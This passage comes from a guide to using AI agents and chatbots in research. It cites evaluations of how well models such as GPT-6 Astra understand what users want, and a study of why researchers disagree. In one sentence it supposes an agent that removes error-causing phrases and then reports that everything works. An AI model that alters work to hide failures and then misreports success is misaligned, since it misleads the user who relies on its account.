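Ruth still has to make sure the agent is doing what she asked. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps in instructions and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that its successor can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what users want. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research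 organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. An agent might, for instance, remove phrases that cause errors and then report that everything works. Ruth should tell the agent not to change her data without asking, and she should read its changes to her code.

### Using AI before talking to an expert

AI can also help Ruth get more out of a call with a researcher. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Ruth could reduce all three problems by asking a chatbot to explain her one-page summary back to her, rewriting whatever it misunderstands, and asking it to search for earlier studies of heads that copy text.

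Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Clearer writing will not settle these disagreements, so discussing them is a better use of the researcher's half-hour than discussing a bug the AI could have found beforehand.
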